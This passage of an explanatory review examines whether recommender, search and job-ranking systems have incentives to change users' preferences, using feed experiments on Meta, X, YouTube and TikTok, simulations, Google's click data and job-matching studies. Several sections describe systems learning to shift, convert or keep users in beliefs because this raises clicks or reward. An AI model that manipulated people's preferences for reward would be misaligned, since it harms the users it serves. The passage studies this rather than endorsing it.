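Part of the dispute is about the word "incentive". For Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues, a system has an incentive to change a user only if the change is a means to reward. The myopic feed gets no reward from the reader's loss of trust, so it has no incentive to cause that loss. In the 2024 paper, an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. By that definition, the clickbait feed has one. The incentive claim uses the narrower meaning, which is better for predicting what a system will do when someone changes its horizon or reward. Neither meaning is enough to predict what happens to users, because a side effect can be as large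 as an intended effect.

Rewarding a system by a person's initial preferences also has the weakness that the result depends on when the company records them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would rate a conspiracy video at −100 today but at +100 once it had made him a believer. A system rewarded by his current rating at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system rewarded by his initial preferences will not convert him if the company recorded them before he became a believer. If the company recorded them afterwards, the system will keep him a believer and restore his belief if he starts to have doubts.

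Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including path-specific ones, and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious proposal requires every version of the person to be at least as well off with the system as without it, each by its own standards. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which must always put some post at the top.

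## Measuring effects on real users

Suppose an experiment finds that people with a ranked feed click on more political stories than people with a chronological one. The ranking may only have shown them more political stories. It may also have made them more interested in politics, in which case they would click on more political stories even if both groups saw the same feed. If so, the new interest could be a by-product of the ranking, or the system could have learned to create it because interested readers click more.

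These explanations need different experiments. Researchers can show that a system changes what people see by comparing feeds. To show that it changes the people themselves, they have to assign feeds at random and then measure the people who received them. To show that it changes people because doing so raised its reward, they have to vary the reward or the horizon and hold everything else constant.

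### Separating the recommender from the user's choices

Researchers can audit what a platform shows using bots, which are automated accounts that watch videos and record the recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports an audit that found a skew towards Republican content. To check whether popularity explained the skew, the researchers modelled what the bots would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos based only on measures such as likes, shares and comments. This kind of audit provides evidence about the feed but not about its effect on users' opinions, because bots have no opinions.

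It is hard to know what real users would have watched or bought without recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. Analysts who counted such clicks had estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But some customers who click on the hat would have searched for one anyway, so counting clicks overstates the recommender's effect.

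*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem by giving several bots the same viewing history. The study used 125 histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same data on all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage.

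On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found much the same for far-left viewers. Earlier work had found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more. The recommendations moderated viewing even more after these bursts, which suggests that the later viewing came from the person's own interest.

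This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to extreme videos, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. It is much weaker evidence that YouTube never changed what these people wanted. They built up their histories while using YouTube, so if its recommendations had helped give someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would attribute that taste to the person rather than to YouTube. The bots also chose videos by rule, whereas a far-right viewer can pick out the only far-right video in a sidebar of thirty.

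In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched bots from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. After 30 to 40 centrist videos, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right history. On the homepage, a few remained after 90. The experiment measures how quickly YouTube's record of a user stops affecting its recommendations, not how easily a person's tastes change, because the bots changed their viewing on instruction. The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently at normal speed.

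### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test the effect of removing the ranking from users' feeds (2023: *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). For three months, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

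People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues report that these users also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, describes two related experiments with Meta. One reduced the content people saw from like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes.

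These experiments took away something people were already used to. Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off for users of X. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from each other.

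| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse such changes. A shortage of participants doesn't explain this, because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Based on the published figures, switching it off is unlikely to have moved people back towards liberal views by more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

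Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see those accounts' posts. In the decision process, the list of followed accounts is part of the stored history, and it can preserve an effect even if the user's preferences would otherwise drift back. The experiment can't show how much of the lasting effect comes from people's opinions and how much from the accounts they follow.

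The same mechanism might explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, though nobody has shown that switching Facebook's algorithm *on* would have changed them. X's chronological users had also actively chosen to leave the default feed, and they may respond differently from other people. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

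On X, engagement and conservative views rose together, but this doesn't show that X gained from changing people's views. The algorithm promoted posts with far more likes and comments, as well as conservative posts. The posts themselves could have raised engagement, with the change in opinion as a side effect.

### Changing one kind of content

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of users' X feeds without the company's help. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for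 undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile. The extension then moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them, each with its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed these feelings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more cooled them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Both effects are only just statistically significant.

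Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of change in American polarization. The final survey came the day after the study ended, so it doesn't show how long the effects last. Anger and sadness also changed in the expected directions while people were using the feed, but neither differed significantly in the final survey.

The feed in this experiment changed people's feelings, but it had no incentive to do so, because it followed a fixed rule written by the researchers and was not trained on a reward. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, even though the repost rate was 1.07% with extra hostile posts and 0.52% without them. The study was far too small to detect the gains of a fraction of a percent that matter to platforms, so it leaves open whether X would gain from such a change.

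*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a related experiment that altered YouTube's recommendations. It compared a slanted system, which mostly offered videos from the same political side as the previous one, with a system that offered an equal mix. People could choose up to five videos in a single session, so the limited effects in the title are those of one session.

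### Why null results leave slow change open

Suppose a feed moves people's opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After seven weeks, the change would be 0.016. Gauthier and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it, because the smallest effect they could have detected four times out of five among people who switched to X's algorithm was about 0.12. If the change continued at the same rate, it would reach 0.6 after five years. There is no evidence that it would, since friends, newspapers and events also influence people. But an experiment of a few weeks can only set an upper limit on the speed of change.

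Some outcomes may also respond more slowly than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than several weeks to change.

Spillovers, which also distort A/B tests, are another reason for caution. These experiments measure what happens when a few people stop using the algorithm while their friends keep using it. The effects could be very different if a whole country stopped.

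### Scoring manipulation in simulations

Simulations can run for as long as researchers like, and they give access to users' preferences. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, use this to score recommenders. Before any recommendations, they show a simulated user each item on its own and record how likely she is to click on it. The items with the highest probabilities are her favourites. They then compare the recommender's list with an unbiased ranking, which orders the same items by her initial preferences:

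ManiScore = exp[ max(0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)) + max(0, (C − C₀)/(C + C₀)) ]

C is the click rate on the recommender's list and F is the share of clicks that go to favourites. C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities for the unbiased ranking. A score of 1 means no manipulation. If a recommender raises the click rate from 0.20 to 0.24 and lowers the favourites' share from 0.8 to 0.6, its score is about 1.26.

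The order of a list can be enough to do this. In one simulation, a traveller chooses between a slow, cheap route and a fast, expensive one. Listing the cheap route next to a third one that is slightly slower and slightly more expensive makes the cheap route look better, even if the traveller would have preferred the fast one.

Either term can raise ManiScore alone, so a recommender that is simply bad at finding someone's favourites will appear manipulative even if it gains no clicks. In a test with simulated users trained on search logs, the ranker LambdaFM got slightly fewer clicks than the ranker SetRank, and a smaller share of them went to favourites, but its ManiScore was higher, at 1.15 against 1.14.

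For longer interactions, Zhu and colleagues use Preference Shift, which compares the user's ranked list of favourites before and after. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The table shows results from a simulation with 20 rounds and ten topics, where good items keep the user in the app for longer.

| Recommender | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks | Preference Shift |
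|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial interests | 0.363 | 0.669 | 0.0024 |
| Plans for total clicks | 0.386 | 0.280 | 0.0203 |
| Predicts clicks, ignoring recent history | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.0074 |
| Predicts clicks, using recent history | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.0140 |

The planner got fewer clicks than the ranking by initial interests for the first nine rounds, and more from the tenth onwards. It also changed preferences about eight times as much. Part of the gap could come from the other system's use of initial interests, rather than from the difference in horizons, since a myopic system would rank by the user's current interests.

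The click predictors had no long-term objective, yet the one that used recent history changed preferences nearly six times as much as the ranking by initial interests. The planner had collected half of that predictor's training data, so the predictor may have learned to imitate it. If so, a company that replaces a far-sighted recommender with a myopic one could preserve some of the old model's influence by training the new model on its logs.

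Zhu and colleagues also simulated players with a neural network trained on data from a NetEase game. Preference Shift was 0.77 under a recommender trained with reinforcement learning, but it was already 0.65 when items were ranked by initial preference, so most of the change would have happened without reinforcement learning. Their conclusion that real users can be manipulated goes too far, because the players were simulated.

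### A test of the incentive claim

A company could test the incentive claim by training two versions of a ranker with the same reward, features and amount of data. One version would be myopic, with γ = 0, and the other would have an effective horizon of, say, 20 sessions. The company would randomly assign each user to one version for six months. YouTube's SlateQ experiment made a similar comparison for three weeks, but it measured engagement rather than preferences.

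For one week before the six months and one week after, everyone would get the same neutral feed, made of items drawn at random from a fixed pool that covers many topics and opinions. The company would measure a user's preferences by her click rates on those items, and her drift by the change in those rates between the two weeks. The common feed is essential because if the company compared clicks on the two versions' own recommendations, it couldn't tell a change in people from a change in what they were offered. The neutral feed may influence people slightly, but it is the same for both groups.

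The company should measure how far each person moved from her own starting point, as well as the average drift. The simulated feed that Kasirzadeh and Evans built pushed left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions, which could leave the average unchanged. Random variation in clicks will make everyone appear to move, but this will affect both experimental groups equally if they see the same number of neutral items.

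If people drifted further under the far-sighted version, the longer horizon must have caused the difference. The drift could still be a side effect, for instance because a better feed kept people in the app for longer and so exposed them to more of everything. To test whether the drift itself raised the reward, the company could give both groups the myopic ranker for a few more weeks. If the people who had used the far-sighted version now clicked more than the other group, mainly on the topics where they had drifted, the change in them would have raised the reward, as the incentive claim requires. A general rise in clicks would be more ambiguous, since it could come from greater trust in the app.

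Finding no difference would not prove that the far-sighted system had no incentive, because it might have had one and failed to learn how to act on it.

#### How many users it would need

To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = 15.7/d²

people in each group. Adjusting for the week before the test reduces this number by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's click rates in the two neutral weeks. The last column assumes that ρ is 0.7.

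| Difference in standard deviations | People per group | With adjustment for the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,100 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 80,000 |

Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 when people went from no algorithm to an algorithm. Changing only the horizon should have a much smaller effect, so 0.02 is a more reasonable target. If one person in five drops out, the test needs 25,000 people per group, or 50,000 in total.

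A correlation of 0.7 requires a fairly long neutral feed. Suppose people click on 10% of political items on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 100 political items a week, random variation in clicks alone would keep the correlation below about 0.74. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations would then change the click rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

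Assigning whole groups of friends to the same version would reduce spillovers but require more people, perhaps twice as many.

### Who could run it

An experiment on fifty thousand users would involve a tiny fraction of a large platform's audience. But only the company can change its ranker's horizon, and it has little reason to publish a result that might embarrass it. The company should also ask participants for consent, since the experiment is meant to test whether one version of the ranker manipulates them.

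Outsiders could train a far-sighted ranker of their own and run it through a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. They would need about 40 times as many participants, and would learn about their own ranker rather than X's.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who are independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on elections and mental well-being. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give A/B test results and data about personalised recommendations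 as examples of what researchers can request.

Article 40 doesn't let researchers order a company to run an experiment. They could ask for the records of a horizon test that a company had already run, and compare what the two groups clicked on after both had returned to the same ranker. This would be weaker evidence than a neutral feed would give, because a personalised ranker would keep showing the two groups different items.

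The Act also requires these platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Without the platform's cooperation, researchers can pay people to switch to or from that version, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's chronological feed. They could use this method to test whether other platforms' algorithms change people, but not whether a longer horizon causes those changes.

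## Applying the analysis to search rankings

Someone who searches the web states what she is looking for, whereas a feed has to infer it. In the decision process for a search engine, the state is her query and its context, such as her language, location and device. The action is an ordered page of results. The feedback is what she clicks on, whether she returns to the results, and whether she rewrites the query.

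In the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, Google had to explain how it uses this feedback. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The court's findings cover Google's click data in some detail because its huge volume was part of Google's advantage over rivals.

### The reward in Google search

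Google employees wrote in an internal document that "if a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." Google measures these reactions with click data, which covers the results a person clicks on, how long she hovers over them, how she scrolls, and whether and how quickly she comes back from a page. A quick return suggests the page didn't help. Rewritten queries are useful too, because someone who misspells a word and then corrects it provides an example for spelling correction.

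Navboost, one of the signals Google uses to rank pages, stores this data almost literally, recording which pages people clicked on after entering a query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "just a giant table". Google builds it from 13 months of clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

Newer signals need fewer clicks. For example, RankEmbed, a deep-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning, uses a hundredth as much training data as earlier ranking models. It learns from search logs and human raters' scores. Google also uses those scores to measure the quality of its results, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. These newer signals supplement Navboost but have not replaced it.

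Clicks and raters' scores create different incentives. Clicks come from the people who use the ranking, so a system rewarded by clicks could gain from changing what those people like. A rater judges results for a query that someone else entered, so a system rewarded by raters' scores would gain little from changing what searchers like. It could still gain if searchers learned to enter easier queries.

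Public evidence suggests that the reward is a page's usefulness for the current query, estimated from clicks and raters' scores. Nobody outside Google knows the weights, so we can't write the reward as a formula the way we can for X.

### Sharing the clicks with rivals

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of this data with "qualified competitors". They will receive the data behind Glue, a larger log that includes Navboost's data. For each search, Glue records the query and its context (the state), the results and other features on the page (the action), and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page (the feedback). Google must also share the click and query data used to train RankEmbed, but not the raters' scores, the models or the ranking signals. Competitors will get the data at least twice, up to a cap that the court had not yet set.

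Google objected that a rival could use the data to train a language model that mimics Google's rankings. The court thought this concern overstated, partly because Google's own expert claimed only that rivals could improve their systems, not that they could match Google's quality. Google said it would appeal (The Current, 2025). In December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) issued a further memorandum on the remedies.

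A rival that treats the shared clicks as a direct record of what users prefer will copy part of Google's ranking, even without meaning to, because people tend to click on whatever Google put first.

### Position bias and its correction

People are more likely to look at results near the top of a page, so those results get more clicks even if they are no better. This is position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which a person clicks on a result if she examines it and finds it relevant:

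P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(relevant)

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for position by dividing each click by the probability that the person examined that position. Ten clicks at a position that people examine 20% of the time count as 10/0.2 = 50.

Suppose 100 people enter the same query, and the search engine puts page A first and page B fifth.

| | Position | Chance of examination | Clicks | Corrected clicks |
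|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Page B | 5 | 20% | 10 | 50 |

Half of the people who examine page B click on it, compared with 40% for page A, so B should be first. But if A is currently first and B is fifth, an engine that ranks by raw clicks will keep A first, because everyone examines the first result and only 20% of people examine the fifth. More data doesn't help, because after 100,000 searches A will have about 40,000 clicks and B about 10,000. Even if everyone who examined B clicked on it, B would get only 20 clicks per 100 searches, compared with A's 40.

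If the engine had started with B first and A fifth, B would have got 50 clicks and A 8, and retraining would have kept that order too. The starting order therefore decides which page stays first, unless the engine applies the correction, in which case B ends up first either way.

Joachims and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation that combined human relevance judgements from Yahoo with artificial clicks. A ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved as they added data, while the corrected ranker approached the performance of one trained on the human judgements. But with little data, the uncorrected ranker did better. The correction gives large weights to a few clicks far down the page, which makes the estimates noisy.

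The correction requires an estimate of how often people examine each position. Joachims and colleagues estimate this by sometimes swapping the top result with a lower one. If a page gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 8 in fifth, people examine fifth place 20% as often as first. Overestimating a low rate is safer than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the engine uses 5%, ten clicks count as 200 instead of 50, and a mediocre page may move to the top.

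A test of the method on a live search engine for scientific articles used a week of swaps and three weeks of ordinary clicks. To compare the corrected ranker with the uncorrected one, the test mixed their results into one list and recorded which ranker's results people clicked on more. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The correction can't help a page that nobody has any chance of seeing, because the page's examination rate is zero and it has no clicks to weight. Google also uses data from users to decide which sites to crawl and how often, so a page's popularity can affect whether it is in the index and can be seen. The engine has to show an unseen page to someone to find out whether it is any good. Online learning to rank does this by experimenting on live results, as a bandit does. *To Model or to Intervene*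 (2019) compares this approach with the correction.

### How far the order moves people

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the order of results affects clicks on Google. They gave 85 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search pages before they appeared. It could swap two of the top three results or hide adverts and shopping boxes. Over five months, they collected about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

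The first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third. If the simple examination model holds, people examine third place 37% as often as first, so ten clicks in third place should count as about 27 in first.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, just as in the example with pages A and B. But Google's original first result got more clicks in that position than the others did when they replaced it. Google's ranking therefore both reflects relevance and creates clicks.

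The experiment was designed to measure *performative power*, which is how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

PP = maxₐ (1/|Q|) Σ_q E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here Q is a set of searches and a is an alternative arrangement of the page. The outcome z is 1 if the person clicks on the result that Google ranked first and 0 if she doesn't. We write z₀ for the outcome under the usual arrangement and zₐ for the outcome under the alternative. Swapping that result with the third lowered the average outcome by 0.27, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.27.

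The measure is meant for cases like Google Shopping, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down and put its own in prominent boxes. In the experiment, on searches with a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding adverts and boxes cut its clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks in the top two results. If similar changes cut those top-two clicks by a smaller average of 53%, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

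The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next. It can therefore show that the order of results changes what people click, but not whether it has a lasting effect on their behaviour.

The best-known experiments on how search rankings affect opinions come from *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. Epstein and Robertson had 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India research election candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone in an experiment could read the same pages, but the pages were ordered to favour different candidates. They concluded that a biased order could raise the number of people who intended to vote for a candidate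 by 20% or more, for example from 50 in 100 to 60.

The effect on an election could be much smaller, because voters have other sources of information and weeks to change their minds again. It is also unclear how much the order itself matters. In 2021 Tim Draws and colleagues showed people search results on debated topics. The results were balanced overall but appeared in different orders. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. A further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they read. If that is right, order influences opinion mainly by affecting which pages people read.

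The researchers set the order of the search results themselves, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they reranked X feeds, so neither experiment shows whether a search engine has an incentive to change opinions.

### The three claims for search

The description claim holds for search, as for any ranking system. Google's ranking, together with its retraining, would also pass Kenton and colleagues' counterfactual test, because the ranking would change if people responded to it differently.

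The public evidence doesn't support the claim that search rankings are trained by reinforcement learning. Navboost is a table of past clicks, and RankEmbed learns from logs and scores. Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't make this reinforcement learning either. It resembles the off-policy correction in YouTube's recommender, but its purpose is to estimate how the searcher would have judged the page regardless of its position. It treats the ranking's influence on clicks as an error to remove, so a page gets no credit for clicks caused by its position.

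The incentive claim is weak for the ranking of results. Google learns how the current search went from clicks and quick returns to the results page, and a rewritten query adds feedback from the next minute or two. Google also tracks sessions and uses earlier searches as context for later ones, which adds to the state but doesn't show that the ranking is optimised over later searches. A longer horizon would also need a careful choice of reward. If Google rewarded its ranking for the number of searches per person, bad results could score well, because people would have to search again.

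DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, by contrast anonymises clicks and doesn't track sessions. If it receives 100 searches for cat pictures, it can't tell whether they came from one person or 100. It therefore can't learn from its logs that a page it showed someone on Monday made her click more on Tuesday. An A/B test that kept the same users in each group could reveal this effect, but DuckDuckGo would need some way to recognise them.

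Google as a company gains from lasting changes in its users, as its work on ads blindness showed. It also benefits when people get into the habit of using Google, and the court found that most searches are habitual. But the court was concerned with the contracts that made Google the default search engine, not the order of its results. In 2020 Google projected that losing its default position on Apple devices would cost it $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion in net revenue.

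### When a language model writes the answer

Google's AI Overviews put an answer written by a language model on the results page, so the engine's action includes a piece of text as well as an ordered list. Navboost can record which pages people clicked after a query, but a newly written answer has no click history. To rank possible answers by the expected response, the engine would need a model that predicts how people will react to new text.

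Clicks can still influence the answer indirectly by helping to choose the pages it draws on, and they may also influence how it is written. Google doesn't use click and query data to pre-train its Gemini models because it decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. But it does use "Search data" to fine-tune the model behind AI Overviews. The plaintiffs never established what kind of data this is or how much it matters, and the court did not order Google to share it.

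The feedback also becomes harder to interpret. A user who asks when a museum closes may leave without clicking because the answer satisfied her or because it was useless. Time on the page doesn't clearly separate the two cases, since a good answer can take a moment or several minutes to read. A rewritten query is better evidence that the answer failed, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to search again.

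A long answer at the top also pushes the links down, so the old examination rates no longer apply. If the chance that someone examines the fifth link falls from 20% to 10%, ten clicks there should count as 100. An engine that still used the old rate would count them as 50 and underrate the page.

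## Applying the analysis to job recommenders and job advertising

A job recommender succeeds only if the job seeker applies and the employer chooses her. The employer often decides weeks later, without the platform observing the decision. In the decision process, the state includes her profile and past applications, the action is a list of vacancies, and the reward is some response to them. The state also has to include the other applicants, because once one person fills a vacancy, nobody else can. A hire usually ends the episode, so the job board loses an active user when its recommendation succeeds.

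### What job platforms reward

Hires happen too rarely and too late to be a convenient reward, so platforms mostly use an earlier response. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at LinkedIn to predict whether a member would apply for a job. They preferred applications to clicks because people consider their qualifications and career before applying, while a click may only show initial interest. But applications are 16 times rarer than skips or clicks.

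*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) gives the reward for a version of InstaJob, which notifies LinkedIn members about new vacancies. An application counts as 1 if it gets the recruiter's attention and as α if not, where α is an undisclosed number between 0 and 1. Suppose a member has a 50% chance of applying to a famous company, whose recruiters respond to 10% of applications like hers, and a 30% chance of applying to a small firm, which responds to 40%. The famous company scores higher only if α is above about 0.26. *LinkSAGE* (2024) describes another LinkedIn model, which is designed to increase the emails, messages and calls that paying members get from recruiters after applying.

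Whether an employer pays also affects how LinkedIn selects a job listing, according to *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan and colleagues, 2024). LinkedIn retrieves unpaid listings by expected applications. For promoted listings, employers pay for each click. LinkedIn selects which of these a person can see using patterns learned from "confirmed hires", members who moved to a new company after applying through LinkedIn. It then ranks them by auction, so employers' bids affect the order.

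Employers pay Indeed for each started application for some kinds of sponsored job, according to Indeed's *Pricing for sponsoring jobs*. Indeed also labels employers with their typical response time (Fortune, 2025). It can therefore measure some replies, but the labels don't show that its ranking rewards replies.

### Applications, hires and the job seeker's interests

Even a perfect prediction of applications or hires would not give the best ranking for the job seeker. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, show why with a model in which applying takes effort and rejection hurts. The value of showing someone a vacancy is

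Γ = pσ ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, and Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. The constant σ measures how much personal taste varies in ways the model can't predict. Since Δ also determines the probability P that she applies, the value equals −pσ ln(1 − P). The table uses this formula for three invented jobs, with σ = 1.

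| | Chance she applies | Chance an application succeeds | Expected hires | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 95% | 2% | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| Job B | 90% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.115 |
| Job C | 40% | 15% | 0.060 | 0.077 |

A system that maximises applications ranks job A first, and one that maximises hires ranks job C first. Job B is best for the job seeker, because she would like it much more than C and has a better chance of getting it than A.

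Bied and colleagues ran two field experiments with the French public employment service. The first compared a ranking by stated preferences, a ranking by predicted hires, and mixtures of the two. Job seekers responded better to the mixtures. The second experiment added a ranking by predicted applications and an approximation of the best ranking under the model. Both new rankings did much better than the original systems, especially on clicks and applications.

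The approximation also beat the application-based ranking on estimated welfare, but by a smaller margin. This suggests that rewarding applications leaves job seekers somewhat worse off in this setting. That conclusion depends on the model, which Bied and colleagues used both to design the ranking and to measure welfare. They also mention earlier experiments, including one by Behaghel and colleagues, in which people were steered towards employers or occupations with better hiring prospects. Researchers can use such experiments to test whether a particular rule works, but these covered only a few rules and had no common measure of welfare to compare them.

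### One hundred seekers and ten vacancies

Unlike a video, which a million people can watch, a vacancy usually goes to one person. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) uses *congestion* to mean recommending some items far more often than others. In a job market, congestion leaves some applicants with little chance of being hired and some vacancies with no applicants.

In a hypothetical example, 100 job seekers each see one recommendation, drawn from 10 vacancies. Half of the people who see the most popular vacancy apply, compared with 30% for each of the other nine. One applicant in five is suitable, and each employer hires one suitable applicant if there is one.

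| | Everyone sees the popular vacancy | Ten people see each vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected applications | 50 | 32 |
| Expected hires | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Average chance of getting a job | 1.0% | 4.8% |

A platform paid per application earns more by sending everyone to the popular vacancy, although this produces about a fifth as many hires.

Rewarding hires doesn't solve the problem if the system considers each person separately. Suppose it learned from a period when ten people saw each vacancy, and those who saw the popular vacancy had a 6.5% chance of getting the job, against 4.6% for people who saw other vacancies. The system would therefore recommend the popular vacancy to all 100 people. But the 6.5% estimate was accurate only while ten people saw that vacancy, and with 100 people seeing it, each person's chance would fall to 1%.

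A small A/B test wouldn't reveal this. If only one of the hundred people received the new recommendations, she would gain from seeing the popular vacancy, and the loss would be spread across the other 99. Platforms can limit congestion directly. LinkedIn has adjusted its job rankings based on how many applications it expects each vacancy to receive, according to *Job Recommender Systems* (2021). Mashayekhi and Lijffijt use optimal transport, a method for finding the best overall allocation between two groups, to spread vacancies more evenly while keeping the recommendations relevant.

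### The Swedish experiment

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a test of a recommender on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board. The system learned only from clicks. It recommended vacancies that had interested people with similar click histories, and the researchers retrained it every day on the previous 30 days of clicks. To limit congestion, they removed vacancies with more than 200 clicks, roughly the most popular 15%.

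The experiment randomly selected half of its 1.9 million users to see recommendations, and half of its 605,000 vacancies to be eligible to appear in them. Users who saw recommendations clicked 44% more on the recommended vacancies and 1% less on others, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%.

Among users in the unemployment register, employment was 0.65% higher. An abstract under a later title, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives the gain as 0.6%. If about 40% of these users would have had work anyway, as before the experiment, the gain is about one more person in work for every 400 users. The effect is small, but showing a few links on a website costs very little.

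The researchers could measure employment because they had access to official registers. Data protection law, as authorities usually interpret it, prevented the employment service from using those registers in its everyday recommendations. The system therefore raised employment without receiving any reward for it, which is a counterexample to the idea that a click-based system can only increase clicks.

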